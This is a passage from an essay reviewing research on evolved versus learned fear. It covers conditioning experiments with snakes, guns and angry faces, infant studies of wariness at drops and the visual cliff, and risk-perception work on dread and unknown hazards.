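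Ohman's group claimed that a fear of snakes and spiders learned from even a mild shock persists after people are told that the shocks are over. In 1977, Hugdahl and Ohman told volunteers this, and their early skin response to circles and triangles disappeared while their response to snakes and spiders remained. A year later Hugdahl got the same result with people he had only threatened with a shock. Soares and Ohman (1993) also hid the pictures by showing each one very briefly and covering it with another image, so people could not report what they had seen. Volunteers who knew that the shocks were over still responded more to the hidden snake or spider that had come with a shock, though less strongly than before.

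Other experiments do not fit this pattern. When Cook, Hodes and Lang gave the instruction in 1986, it removed the learned response to snakes and spiders as well as to flowers and mushrooms. Even the positive results differ on which response shows the effect. Researchers often score two skin responses, an early one just after the picture appears, which mostly reflects attention, and a later one, which reflects anticipation of the shock. Hugdahl and Ohman found that the early response to snakes and spiders resisted instruction, but the later response persisted for shapes and not for snakes and spiders. Lipp and Edwards (2002) found resistance only in the later response. This inconsistency makes it more likely that the effect is a chance result.

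Hugdahl and Ohman excluded people who admitted doubting the instruction, but they did not ask volunteers during extinction whether they still expected a shock. Dawson, Schell and Banis asked this in *Greater Resistance to Extinction of Electrodermal Responses Conditioned to Potentially Phobic CSs* (1986). They told 144 students that the experiment was a memory test, which made it harder to notice which picture came before the shock. The students showed no learned skin response, either to snakes and spiders or to neutral pictures, until they had worked out the connection. During extinction, the response and the expectation of a shock faded together. This is closer to Davey's view than to Seligman's, but it does not show which one caused the other.

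Most of these studies also compared one group that saw only snakes and spiders with another that saw only neutral pictures. Mertens, Raes and De Houwer pointed out in 2016 that a session full of snakes may make people more anxious in general, which could affect what they learn. Showing both kinds of picture to the same person avoids this problem. Luck and Lipp did this with a snake, a spider, a bird and a fish, and again found some resistance to instruction for the snake and spider, but only in the later response.

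Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020) followed this up in *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning* with three experiments of the same design. In the first, volunteers learned to respond to pictures of pointed guns, and the response did not survive the instruction. The second used snakes and spiders and gave some evidence, though inconclusive, that the response survived. The third used both kinds of threat, and the instruction clearly reduced the learned response to both, with no difference between them.

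Luck and colleagues took this as support for a socio-cultural explanation, in which people respond similarly to snakes and guns because they have learned that both are dangerous. The results are evidence against the claim that fear of snakes persists regardless of what a person knows. They are weaker evidence about where the fear comes from, because an inherited readiness to fear snakes could still fade when a person has good information. People who know that the electrode is off have a reason to relax, unlike a hiker facing a live snake.

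The lasting dislike may be more relevant to phobias than the skin response is. Seligman's dislike of sauce béarnaise outlasted the reason for it, which he thought was a mark of prepared learning. But in Luck and Lipp's experiments, people also went on disliking neutral pictures after being told that the shocks were over.

### Angry faces

Ohman thought that evolution had prepared people to fear threatening members of their own species as well as predators. In 1978, he and Ulf Dimberg repeated the two-picture design with photographs of faces. Each volunteer saw two people, who both looked angry, happy or neutral, and got a shock with one of them. All three groups learned to respond differently to the two people, but only the group that saw angry faces kept doing so after the shocks stopped.

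There is now much more research on faces. Ney, O'Donohue and colleagues (2022), in *Angry and fearful compared to happy or neutral faces as conditional stimuli*, found 30 studies and pooled 18 of them. The difference in response between the face paired with a shock and the safe face was larger for angry or fearful faces than for happy or neutral ones, by a small to moderate amount, which gives some support for preparedness. However, the advantage was clearer against neutral faces than against happy ones, and the researchers think this is probably because neutral faces are less arousing. If so, part of the apparent readiness to fear angry faces is a readiness to learn about arousing faces in general.

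Angry and fearful faces also drew larger skin responses before any shocks, while the volunteers were getting used to the pictures. This response may be innate, or people may have learned it, since by adulthood everyone has had trouble with someone angry.

Learned prejudice may also slow extinction. Mallan, Sax and Lipp (2009) showed white Australians Chinese or white male faces paired with shocks. The learned response persisted during extinction only for the Chinese faces, and it disappeared when the experimenter said the shocks were over. A fear that fades slowly is therefore not necessarily hard to reason away.

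### Whether a small effect could explain phobias

Del Giudice thinks the effect on extinction is probably real and matters for the theory of learning, but may be too weak to account for phobias. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the tendency to develop a lasting fear of something follows a bell curve, and 2% of people have it strongly enough to be diagnosed with a phobia. An advantage of .012 would shift the curve by about a fifth of a standard deviation, raising that share to a little over 3%. Phobias of snakes presumably outnumber phobias of flowers by a much larger ratio.

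The calculation depends on a fading skin response being a good model of a phobia, which is doubtful when the shocks are mild and the snakes are photographs. Ohman and Mineka suggest that snakes may differ from other things mainly in how little it takes to create a strong fear of them, but in 2001 they knew of no experiment that had tested this. A phobia of snakes can also last without resisting extinction, because avoiding snakes preserves the fear.

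Cook and Mineka's monkeys showed a much clearer bias than people did, but in how they acquired the fear rather than in how long it lasted. The monkeys learned by watching another monkey panic, while people in the human experiments received a mild shock to the arm or hand. The weak results in people therefore do not refute the monkey experiments, but they add little support to them.

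## Is the fear of heights inborn or learned by moving?

Heights appear on most lists of ancestral threats. In one respect they are a better test case than snakes, because psychologists can put an infant near a drop before anyone has told the infant that drops are dangerous, then watch what changes once the infant can crawl and walk. Adults do fear heights. In the 2026 experiment by Štolhoferová and colleagues, people who rated pictures of heights as more frightening also had stronger skin responses to them. Researchers disagree about how the fear arises.

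### The visual cliff

In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described an apparatus they called the *visual cliff*, a large sheet of heavy glass raised off the floor with a board across the middle. On one side they fixed a checked cloth directly under the glass, so that the surface looked solid. On the other they laid the same cloth about four feet below, so that the floor seemed to drop away. The glass would safely hold an infant who crawled off the board on either side.

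Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months, whose mothers called to them from each side in turn. The 27 infants who left the board all crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled onto the deep side. Chicks and young goats, which can walk within a day of hatching or birth, avoided the deep side without any experience.

Many psychologists took the visual cliff results as evidence of an inborn fear. Falls kill, so natural selection would favor one, and the animals avoided the drop as soon as they could be tested. The psychiatrist John Bowlby later classed heights among the "natural clues to danger". Rodkey, in *A brief history of Eleanor Gibson's visual cliff research*, warns that summaries of the study often oversimplify it or get it wrong. Gibson and Walk were more careful on this point, acknowledging that the human results did not prove that avoidance was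 innate and relying on the other animals for that claim.

The human results are hard to interpret because an infant has to be able to crawl to take the test. Every infant Gibson and Walk saw crawl away from the deep side had already been crawling, some of them for months. The goat results don't help much, because a goat is on its feet near real drops on its first day, with no time to learn about them, while a human infant can't go anywhere for most of its first year.

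### What crawling changes

Mothers report that newly crawling infants will go over the edge of a bed or staircase if nobody stops them, but avoid such edges two to four weeks later. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews laboratory evidence of the same change. New crawlers head directly for their mothers across the deep side of the visual cliff, but later refuse to. When an experimenter lowers infants onto the deep side, younger infants' hearts slow down, a sign of attention, while older infants' hearts speed up, which is more likely a sign of fear.

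Age alone does not explain infants' wariness of heights. In a 1984 experiment, only 35% of infants who had been crawling for an average of 11 days avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, compared with 65% of those who had been crawling for 41 days, though all were seven and a half to eight and a half months old. In *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992), Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian collected four studies that also linked this wariness to experience of moving around. Infants who had moved around in a wheeled baby walker were wary of heights, while a child with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness for as long as he could not move around by himself.

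Infants can see depth two or three months before they begin to avoid heights, so the onset of depth perception does not explain the avoidance. Six-month-olds who cannot yet crawl stretch out their arms when an experimenter lowers them toward the shallow side of the visual cliff, but not when they are lowered toward the deep side. They evidently see the difference, yet they land quite happily on their bellies over the drop. Infants also don't seem to learn to avoid heights by falling, since researchers have found little or no relation between how often infants have fallen and whether they avoid an edge.

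Infants who crawl early may still differ from those who crawl late in other ways, such as how fast their brains mature. Audun Dahl and colleagues addressed this in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013) by randomly choosing which infants, none of whom could crawl, would learn to drive a small motorised cart with a joystick. The training lasted 15 days, according to LiveScience's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. The researchers then lowered all the infants onto both the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff. Heart rates differed more between the two sides in the infants who had driven the cart.

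This is strong evidence that moving around by oneself contributes to wariness of heights, but it is less clear how much of an ordinary infant's wariness arises this way. The difference was measured by heart rate because infants who cannot crawl have no way of avoiding anything. Ueno and others from the same team had found, however, that testing infants by lowering them and by letting them cross leads to the same conclusions.

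### Feeling oneself move by sight

In 1990 Bennett Bertenthal and Joseph Campos proposed an explanation based on *visual proprioception*, the sense of one's own movement that comes from vision. People notice it when the train beside theirs pulls out and they feel as if they are moving. As a person moves forward, the scene ahead spreads outward from a point, while the scene at the edges of vision streams past in parallel. This streaming is a very effective cue to self-movement.

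According to Bertenthal and Campos, an infant carried in someone's arms gets little use from the streaming of the scene at the edges of vision. The infant may face backward or sideways while the adult walks forward, so the streaming has no regular connection with the direction of travel. Once infants move by themselves, they mostly look where they are going, and the streaming begins to match their own movement. They come to depend on it for balance, which leaves the centre of vision free for steering.

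At the edge of a drop, this information disappears. The nearest surface below is so far away that swaying the head or body hardly changes the view. The inner ear and muscles still signal movement but the eyes do not, and the infant may also become less steady. On this account, this is what makes heights alarming. It would explain why people describe heights as dizzying and can come to fear them without ever falling. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), a paper on mice, describes similar theories of adult fear, although it treats the reaction as innate.

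To test the idea, researchers use a *moving room*, a small enclosure with patterned walls that slide back and forth while the floor stays still. The moving walls can make a 13-month-old standing inside fall over. Dahl's group moved only the side walls and used sensors under the infant's seat to measure how closely the infant swayed with them. Among infants who had just begun to crawl, those who swayed more with the walls were more likely to avoid the deep side of the cliff, but no more likely to avoid the shallow side. Driving the cart also made infants sway more with the walls, and only the drivers who swayed more had the larger heart-rate difference on the cliff.

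That last result fits the theory well but does not confirm every step of it. The experiment randomized which infants got the cart, but not how much each infant's swaying changed. An infant who paid closer attention while driving might have become both more responsive to the walls and warier of heights, without one change causing the other.

A more direct test restores the missing information. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment, still in progress in 2013, in which infants crossed the deep side through a corridor. The walls were either plain white or covered in patterned cloth, and neither indicated that the glass was solid. Infants with more than six weeks of crawling experience were more likely to cross between the patterned walls. The data were preliminary, but the explanation based on falls would not predict this result.

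The cart is also a problem for the idea that infants learn to use this information because crawling makes them work to keep their balance, since a cart that holds them up should teach them little. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (2019) suggests, speculatively, that experiencing the match between one's own movement and the view streaming past may be enough, especially when driving takes little effort. Crawling is not the only route either, because some infants in Dahl's group without a cart responded to the moving walls. These infants also tended to show signs of wariness.

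If Bertenthal and Campos are right, a fear of heights did not need to evolve as an inborn trait. Almost every healthy infant starts to move around and gets the experience needed to learn it. The learned fear could therefore be nearly as universal as an inborn one.

### Infants who walk over the edge

The visual cliff's safety glass protects infants but weakens the test. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that the cliff looks dangerous but feels solid, so infants soon discover that they can cross, and researchers can test each infant only once. The glass can also hide mistakes. In a 1985 experiment in which mothers made frightened faces from the far side, 11 of 17 infants went over the edge onto the glass and then turned back. The researchers counted them as having avoided the drop, but without the glass they would have fallen.

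Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, removed the glass. Infants stood or crouched on a platform beside a second platform that an assistant could lower by up to 90 centimetres, which was more than the infants' height. Adults on the far side called to them and offered toys and snacks, and an experimenter beside the infant caught any who fell. The researchers began with small drops and adjusted the height according to how each infant did, until they found the largest drop that infant could manage.

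One study compared 16 twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers with 17 of the same age who had just begun to walk. The crawlers went over small drops and refused the ones that were too big for them. The new walkers stepped off both small and impossible drops. They walked over the 90-centimetre edge on half the trials, and 63% of them did so at least once. Eighteen-month-olds who had been walking for months refused to walk over dangerous drops, but often found another way down.

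Karasik and colleagues repeated the test with 30 infants, without toys or snacks. On some trials the mother encouraged the infant, and on others she told the infant to stay.

| Infants | Average experience in that posture | Largest drop managed, on average | Trials on which they went over the 90 cm edge when encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 crawlers, 12 months old | 4.3 months crawling | 12 cm | Very few |
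| 10 new walkers, 12 months old | 1.4 months walking | 5 cm | 45% |
| 9 experienced walkers, 18 months old | 5.4 months walking | 16 cm | Very few |

The new walkers had crawled for about three and a half months before the test, nearly as long as the crawlers had. If crawling had given the new walkers a fear of heights, they should have kept it when they began to walk. Both groups were the same age, so age does not explain the difference either.

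Karen Adolph had already compared sitting and crawling in the same infants in *Specificity of Learning* (2000). She tested 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap that she could widen. They had been sitting up for an average of 104 days but crawling for only 45. When they sat at the edge and leaned out for a toy, they usually avoided gaps they could not span, falling on 19% of trials. They fell into such gaps on 61% of trials when crawling toward a toy on the far side. Six of them tried every gap while crawling, including one 90 centimetres wide.

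The infants learned little from falling. Whenever one fell on the first attempt to cross a gap, Adolph offered the same gap again, and 88% of the time the infant tried it again. Most had fussed a little when they fell, so falling was unpleasant. They probably had not learned that the experimenter would always catch them, because they were less reckless when sitting.

### Avoiding a drop without fearing it

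Adolph concludes that infants learn what their bodies can do. In each posture they have to discover how far they can sway before they topple, and what they learn while sitting helps little with crawling because the body pivots around different joints and uses different muscles. Psychologists call such possibilities for action *affordances*, and they differ between children, so a 20-centimetre drop that one child can walk down may be too high for another.

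In *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, Adolph, Kretch and LoBue argue that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and that there is no compelling evidence that infants fear heights at all. They think an infant who stops at an edge may simply see that crawling will not work there, as an adult walks around a pond without being afraid of it. *Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019) extends the criticism to the supposed early fears of snakes, spiders and strangers. The SRCD press release *Infants' Avoidance of Drop-Off Reflects Specific Motor Ability, Not Fear* (2012) cites the experienced walkers, who scooted or backed down the large drops, as evidence that these infants were not afraid.

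That evidence is only moderately good, because someone nervous on a ladder also climbs down backwards, and carefully, because they are nervous. The heart-rate results are harder for Adolph to explain. An infant being lowered by someone else has no decision to make about crawling, yet the infant's heart speeds up. A faster heartbeat could reflect effort or a loss of balance, but it suggests more than a calm judgment. Infants could have both a wariness that comes from losing visual information and a separate judgment about whether they can get down.

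Another experiment by Kretch and Adolph supports the claim about judgment. They gave infants narrow and wide bridges to cross over a drop of either 17 or 71 centimetres. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the infants were more cautious on narrower bridges, but no more cautious above the deeper drop. They seemed to respond to the chance of falling and not to how badly a fall would hurt. An evolved fear of heights should surely depend at least partly on height. It might still do so for much bigger drops, and the researchers suggested testing a wider range.

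### Does caution carry over from crawling to walking?

Other researchers dispute the finding that new walkers must relearn to avoid drop-offs. In 2005 Witherington and colleagues found that new walkers avoided the deep side of the visual cliff more consistently than crawlers of the same age. They counted infants as crossing only when all four limbs were on the glass, which would have missed some falls, but that can hardly reverse the result.

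In their 2020 preprint *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues criticise the adjustable drop-off on different grounds. The adult hovering beside the infant could affect how the infant behaves, and a long series of drops is unlike coming upon a cliff once. They instead tested each infant once at a real 75-centimetre drop, in a climbing harness with a loose rope. Of 58 crawlers, 18 fell. Each extra month of moving around independently nearly doubled the odds that a crawler would avoid the drop. Among 44 walkers, avoidance was associated with how long they had crawled, but not with how long they had walked.

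Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues then followed 25 infants over time in *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking* (2021). They report that the infants avoided falling when they were experienced crawlers and did no worse after about three weeks of walking. Karasik's new walkers had walked for about twice as long and still went over the edge, so more walking practice among Burnay's infants cannot explain the disagreement.

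The difference in procedure is the most likely reason the results disagree. In Karasik's experiment, infants had an average of 44 trials before the main test, starting with drops of about a centimetre, which may have put them in the habit of stepping down. Adolph can reply that the experienced crawlers went through the same routine and still refused, and that infants she followed for months on slopes grew more cautious. Burnay's infants may have remembered the apparatus from their first visit, and 25 infants is a small sample for concluding that nothing changed.

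Adolph's findings on slopes remain hard to reconcile with Burnay's account. Adolph found that infants who had just begun to walk would refuse a steep slope when she started them on hands and knees, then walk straight down it when she started them upright on the next trial. Some of what infants learn by crawling may carry over to walking, but they still need practice in the new posture to judge a particular slope or drop.

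### Fear without a fall

None of these researchers thinks that infants need a bad fall to become wary. Richie Poulton and Ross Menzies went further in a 2002 review, arguing that some fears need no relevant learning at all. On this *non-associative* account, once people have matured enough, most fear certain ancestral dangers the first time they meet them. The fear then fades with repeated harmless contact, and people have phobias when it did not fade or came back. Hoehl and colleagues describe the same idea for snakes and spiders, where it would explain why phobias are not more common.

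*Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety* describes a long-running study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand. Children injured in falls during middle childhood were less likely to report a fear of heights at 18. If children learned to fear heights from painful falls, the injured children should have been more afraid. This is better evidence than asking phobic adults how their fear began, because the study recorded the injuries years before it asked about the fear.

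The link between falls and less fear of heights is strong evidence against the idea that falls usually cause the fear, but it does not show that the fear is inborn. Fearless children probably climb more trees and so fall more often, which would produce the same pattern even if each fall made a child slightly more afraid. Children who climb a lot also have many safe climbs for every injury, which could reduce their fear. The snake handlers in Bangkok who had been bitten were also unafraid of snakes, most likely for both reasons. *Adventurous Play* favours the explanation based on safe climbs, suggesting that playing at heights both reduces fear and builds skill.

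A broader objection is that Poulton and Menzies infer an inborn fear from the absence of a bad experience, but fear can be learned without one. A child may learn it by watching a frightened parent, as Mineka's monkeys learned fear from one another. More importantly, Dahl's infants became warier after driving a cart for two weeks, though nothing bad happened to them in it. In an interview about their past, they would appear to have a fear they never learned. Under Poulton and Menzies's account, a child who has matured enough also fears heights at the first encounter, but infants' wariness is more closely related to how long they have been moving around than to their age.

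Evidence from later childhood partly fits this account. *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance* cites a survey in which 34% of children aged 8 to 10 felt distressed at heights, starting at an average age of about six. In up to 48% of them, the distress had gone by age 10, as expected if harmless contact reduces the fear. But only 4.5% of adults who were troubled by heights said the problem began in their first ten years. If phobias were childhood fears that never faded, that figure should be much higher. Adults may have forgotten when the problem began, but the researchers suspect two separate conditions, one that starts early and usually passes, and another that starts later and usually persists.

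### Caution that depends on a skill

A cobra is dangerous to every monkey in a troop, so an inherited readiness to fear things shaped like snakes can be useful throughout life. The danger of a drop depends on the infant's size and skill. In Karasik's experiment, the largest drop that an infant could manage ranged from 1 to 28 centimetres, and any one infant's limit changes within weeks as the infant grows and practises. Evolution could supply a general unease about losing one's balance, but it could not specify the height at which a particular child should stop. The child has to learn that, and at least some of the learning seems to be specific to the posture in which it happened.

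This leaves a gap whenever an infant gains a new skill. *Infant Drowning Prevention* makes the same point about water, arguing that infants' sense of what they can safely do lags behind their ability to move. General caution did not fill the gap in the new walkers, though it ought to have, since walking is about as unfamiliar as anything a one-year-old does. Karasik and colleagues suggest that the infants were unaware that they did not know what to do.

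When Adolph's group put 18-month-olds, who were more experienced walkers, in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, the infants became unsure even about gentle slopes they could normally walk down, and began to follow their mothers' advice about them. New walkers made much less use of such advice, and went over a 90-centimetre drop on 30% of trials even when their mothers told them to stay.

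## Do people fear modern hazards too little?

Adolph's new walkers stepped off high edges because their caution had not caught up with their new abilities. A species can have a similar problem if its surroundings change faster than natural selection can respond. A trait that helped its ancestors may then serve it badly, which biologists call an *evolutionary mismatch*. The usual example is the human taste for sugar, which helped people find ripe fruit in the past but now draws them to soft drinks.

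The mismatch claim is that a modern threat provokes less fear than an ancestral threat that is equally dangerous today, because natural selection has not had time to produce a fear of it. On this view, people are afraid of snakes, which kill almost nobody in rich countries, and calm about cars, which kill many people. Even if this pattern is real, the explanation could be wrong. People may instead be calm about cars because they have ridden in them since infancy and general caution fades with harmless contact. General caution also predicts that people will fear a technology too much while it is new, which the mismatch claim does not.

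### Deaths and danger

Guns killed almost 47,000 people in the United States in 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Road crashes killed about 41,000, and electric current kills several hundred in a typical year. The CDC estimates that venomous snakes kill about five people a year, yet phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of guns.

*Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* reports an estimated 125,000 deaths from snakebite a year worldwide, particularly in Asia and Africa, and a negligible number in Central Europe. Road crashes kill about ten times as many people worldwide as snakes do. But a fear of snakes suits the surroundings of a farmer in rural India, though not those of a Londoner.

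Even within one country, death counts alone do not show how much fear a hazard warrants. Most Americans travel by car nearly every day, and many go for years without coming near a rattlesnake. Fear is useful during an encounter, so it should depend on how dangerous each encounter is, but nobody counts the encounters with snakes that end harmlessly. Snakebites also maim people who survive them. For Africa, the same paper gives yearly estimates of 268,471 bites that injected venom, 12,290 deaths and 14,766 amputations. About one victim in 22 dies, and slightly more have an amputation.

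Under Nesse's rule, the right level of fear also depends on how much a person loses by avoiding the danger. Someone who backs away from a snake loses a few seconds, while someone who refuses to get into a car may lose a job. So a driver can be right to stay calm about a danger that a hiker would be right to avoid at the same odds. Death figures also reflect the precautions people already take. Electricity kills few people partly because engineers insulate wires and install circuit breakers, and fear of snakes may be part of the reason they kill few Americans.

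Nearly three in five American gun deaths are suicides, which a stronger fear of armed strangers would not prevent.

Psychologists can avoid some of these difficulties in the laboratory, where a picture of a gun and a picture of a snake can signal the same shock. Such experiments test whether modern and ancestral threats have different effects when the unpleasant event is the same, not whether people fear guns as much as they should. If the mismatch claim is right, the effects should differ.

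### Outlets and guns as signals of a shock

An electrical outlet is a good cue for such a test because people know that outlets can give shocks and snakes cannot. If this knowledge governs learning, a learned fear of outlets should last longer than a learned fear of snakes. But when Hugdahl and Kärker compared such cues in 1981, the learned response to snakes and spiders resisted extinction more than the response to electrical equipment did.

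This is one of the better results for the narrow account, but ordinary learning can explain it too. By adulthood, people have used outlets thousands of times without harm, while few volunteers have had that many harmless encounters with snakes. This experience may protect people from learning to fear outlets, as it may have protected Bangkok's snake handlers. A fairer test would use a modern hazard that people know to be dangerous but have rarely handled, such as a gun.

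Cook, Hodes and Lang included guns and rifles among the man-made objects in their six 1986 experiments. Skin responses to snakes and spiders again faded more slowly, but according to the abstract on PsychTable, only when the unpleasant event was felt on the skin rather than heard. This fits poorly with a simple theory of prepared fear, since a loud noise is frightening too. It suggests that people hold on to a pairing longer when the cue and event go together, as a snake and a bite on the skin do.

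Learned fear of guns should be stronger when the gun looks ready to fire and its picture is paired with a loud noise, because people associate guns with a bang. In *Are We Afraid of Different Categories of Stimuli in Identical Ways?*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2013) describe a later experiment in which guns and snakes pointing at the viewer drew similar skin responses during extinction, and they think the sound of the guns may have been the reason. Anders Flykt, Francisco Esteves and Ohman himself found much the same in 2007 with pictures of guns and snakes aimed at the viewer, shown for a fortieth of a second and then masked, so that the volunteers could hardly have seen them consciously. On Ohman's theory, only ancestral threats should have drawn that kind of automatic response. The result also fits the finding by Luck and colleagues that learned fears of guns and snakes both fade when people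 know the shocks are over.

Tan and colleagues directly tested whether the surroundings of a threat matter. They showed 42 students at Peking University 120 pictures of animals and objects, some unpleasant, such as spiders, snakes, guns and syringes, and some neutral, such as cows and hammers. Half of the pictures included a person or part of one, such as a hand. Other raters had judged the animals and the objects equally unpleasant and equally arousing.

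Unpleasant animals drew larger skin responses than unpleasant objects, but only when no person was in the picture. A snake can bite unaided, whereas a gun can do nothing until someone picks it up, so the volunteers may have responded to how immediate the danger was. In another experiment, however, Tan and colleagues showed the pictures for only 40 milliseconds and masked them, and the animals drew larger responses with or without a person. That is some evidence for a quick response to animals that doesn't depend on working out the situation. But the raters had matched the pictures at normal viewing times, so the two sets may still have differed in how much a person could pick up in 40 milliseconds.

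### Finding a gun among flowers

Isabelle Blanchette found in 2006 that pictures of guns and syringes caught people's attention at least as well as pictures of snakes and spiders. She used *visual search*, a test in which a person looks for the odd picture out in a grid and presses a button on finding it. Psychologists use it to check whether people notice ancestral threats such as snakes faster than modern ones such as guns, as they should if evolution made them quick to notice snakes.

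Elaine Fox and colleagues got a similar result a year later. People found guns as efficiently as snakes, and both more efficiently than flowers, mushrooms or toasters. Toasters are also modern and man-made, so those qualities cannot explain the advantage of guns. Fox and colleagues suggested that people quickly find whatever is relevant to them, threatening or not. If so, someone looking for breakfast might find toasters quickly too.

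The findings are mixed. In *Spider vs. guns*, Abado, Aue and Okon-Singer (2023) gave people a hint about which picture was likely to appear, then showed them a grid with eight similar pictures and one that stood out, which could be a bird, a spider, a phone or a gun. The researchers had previously found that hints changed how people searched for neutral things but had little effect on how they searched for spiders. In this study, hints did change how people searched for guns. So expectation may affect attention to spiders less than attention to guns, even if guns are no harder to find.

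Visual search measures attention, so LoBue's distinction between noticing and fearing applies here too. But the experiments do rule out the idea that modern threats go unnoticed because natural selection never prepared people to see them.

### A review with a different answer for each method

Soheil Shapouri and Leonard Martin collected the experiments that had compared the two kinds of threat. Shapouri (2023), in *Ecological Threats to Human Survival*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Georgia, summarises what they found, and the answer depended on the method:

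| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fear conditioning | Far from conclusive |
| Illusory correlation (overestimating how often harm followed a picture) | Present for both kinds of threat |
| Attention | Tentatively, faster reactions to modern threats |
| Brain imaging | Preliminary signs that different networks handle the two kinds |

The attention result is the opposite of what preparedness predicts. Shapouri sees support for the theory only in brain imaging. He describes a common pattern in which modern threats produce more activity in the cortex, while ancestral threats produce more in older structures beneath it, such as the amygdala.

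That pattern is less clear-cut than it sounds. Štolhoferová and colleagues describe one of the studies Shapouri cites for it, by Dhum and others, in which ancestral threats produced more activity in the amygdala and thalamus but also in several areas of the cortex. Modern threats produced more activity in regions involved in memory and context, which would make sense if people have to recall what a modern object does before they know whether to worry about it. But a difference in where the brain is active does not show which threat frightens people more.

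Shapouri's most useful criticism is that nearly all the experiments used pictures of animals such as snakes to represent ancestral threats and pictures of guns to represent modern ones. They left out droughts, floods and volcanic eruptions, which also threatened human ancestors. A difference in how people respond to snakes and guns might therefore reflect something particular to snakes or guns, rather than a general difference between old and new hazards.

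### Sweating at heights, snakes, guns and disease

The 2026 experiment by Štolhoferová and colleagues covered a wider range of threats. Each of the 119 volunteers saw one kind, chosen at random: venomous snakes, heights, guns or airborne disease. The disease pictures showed people sneezing, crowding or wearing masks, and medical staff with patients in intensive care. Every volunteer saw 28 threatening pictures, alternating with 28 pictures of single leaves, for five seconds each. The experimenter waited for the skin signal to settle before showing each new picture.

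| Pictures | Chance of a skin response | Average size of the response, in kiloohms | Average fear rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights | 42% | 20.7 | 2.79 |
| Venomous snakes | 20% | 12.2 | 3.41 |
| Guns | 19% | 11.2 | 3.16 |
| Airborne disease | 16% | 9.8 | 2.57 |
| Leaves | 12% | 9.8 | Not rated |

All four threats drew responses more often than the leaves did. Heights drew them far more often than any other threat, while snakes, guns and disease did not differ significantly from one another. The size of the responses followed a similar pattern, though the press release for the experiment obscured it. Scimex's *Are you more afraid of modern or ancestral threats?* (2026) reports that reactions were more intense for the two ancestral threats, heights and snakes, than for guns and disease. This is true of the averages, and only heights and snakes drew significantly larger responses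 than leaves. But when Štolhoferová and colleagues compared the threats directly, only heights differed from all the others, and the responses to snakes were not significantly larger than those to guns. Snakes averaged 12.2, just above the threshold for differing from leaves, and guns averaged 11.2, just below it.

Responses to heights and snakes also differed. Snakes had the highest fear ratings and heights the second lowest, although heights produced by far the most sweating. Fear ratings were linked to skin responses for heights, guns and disease, but not for snakes. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of snakes did tend to have larger skin responses to them, with a correlation of 0.42 among the 27 people who completed it. That was the only significant correlation among the many that the researchers tested between questionnaires and skin responses, so it could be a fluke.

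Štolhoferová and colleagues suggest that people react to snakes largely without conscious thought, which would explain why sweating did not track the fear ratings. A simpler possibility is that the snakes were too much alike, since all 28 were vipers in a natural setting and none was attacking. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with a much wider range of snakes, found a correlation of 0.77 between a snake picture's average fear rating and the average size of the skin response to it.

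The comparison between threats has weaknesses too. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between snakes and guns. Different people saw each threat, and about four in five were women. Guns are uncommon in the Czech Republic, and only some of the photographs showed a gun pointed at the camera, as in the conditioning experiments where guns had matched snakes. The photographs of heights looked down as if from the edge, which may have made the danger feel more immediate than a resting viper did. Masks had also become an ordinary sight by the time of the experiment, near the end of the Covid-19 pandemic.

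None of this supports a general rule that people don't fear modern threats. If a threat's age were what mattered, snakes should have resembled heights more than they resembled guns, but they did not.

### Dread and the unknown

Sweating at a photograph is some way from deciding whether to live near a power station. Judgments of that second kind are the subject of *risk perception* research, which the psychologist Paul Slovic began in the 1970s with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. They asked groups of Americans to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, and put the same list to a small panel of professional risk assessors. Some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is the riskiest, were these:

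| Hazard | League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Electric power (not nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

All the hazards in the table are modern, and the public did not rank all of them low. Cars and handguns came near the top of every list. The public ranked electricity and X-rays much lower than the experts did, and nuclear power much higher.

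The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard, yet when Slovic's group asked how many deaths each hazard would cause in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure. It stood out in their estimates for a disastrous year, when many of them expected an enormous number of deaths. The experts' risk ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing. So the experts and the lay groups were partly answering different questions.

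Slovic's group then had people rate each hazard on a series of qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary, and looked for the few dimensions that best summarised the ratings. One, which they called *dread*, combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and risks that fall unfairly on people who get none of the benefits. The other, *unknown* risk, reflects how far a hazard is unobservable, new, poorly understood by science, and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both, while handguns scored fairly high on dread and low on unknown risk.

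How risky people judged a hazard to be depended mainly on dread. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly. The unknown dimension, which is close to what general caution responds to, mattered much less. This counts against the idea that people fear technologies mainly because they are unfamiliar, although unfamiliarity could still matter indirectly if people feel less in control of what they do not understand.

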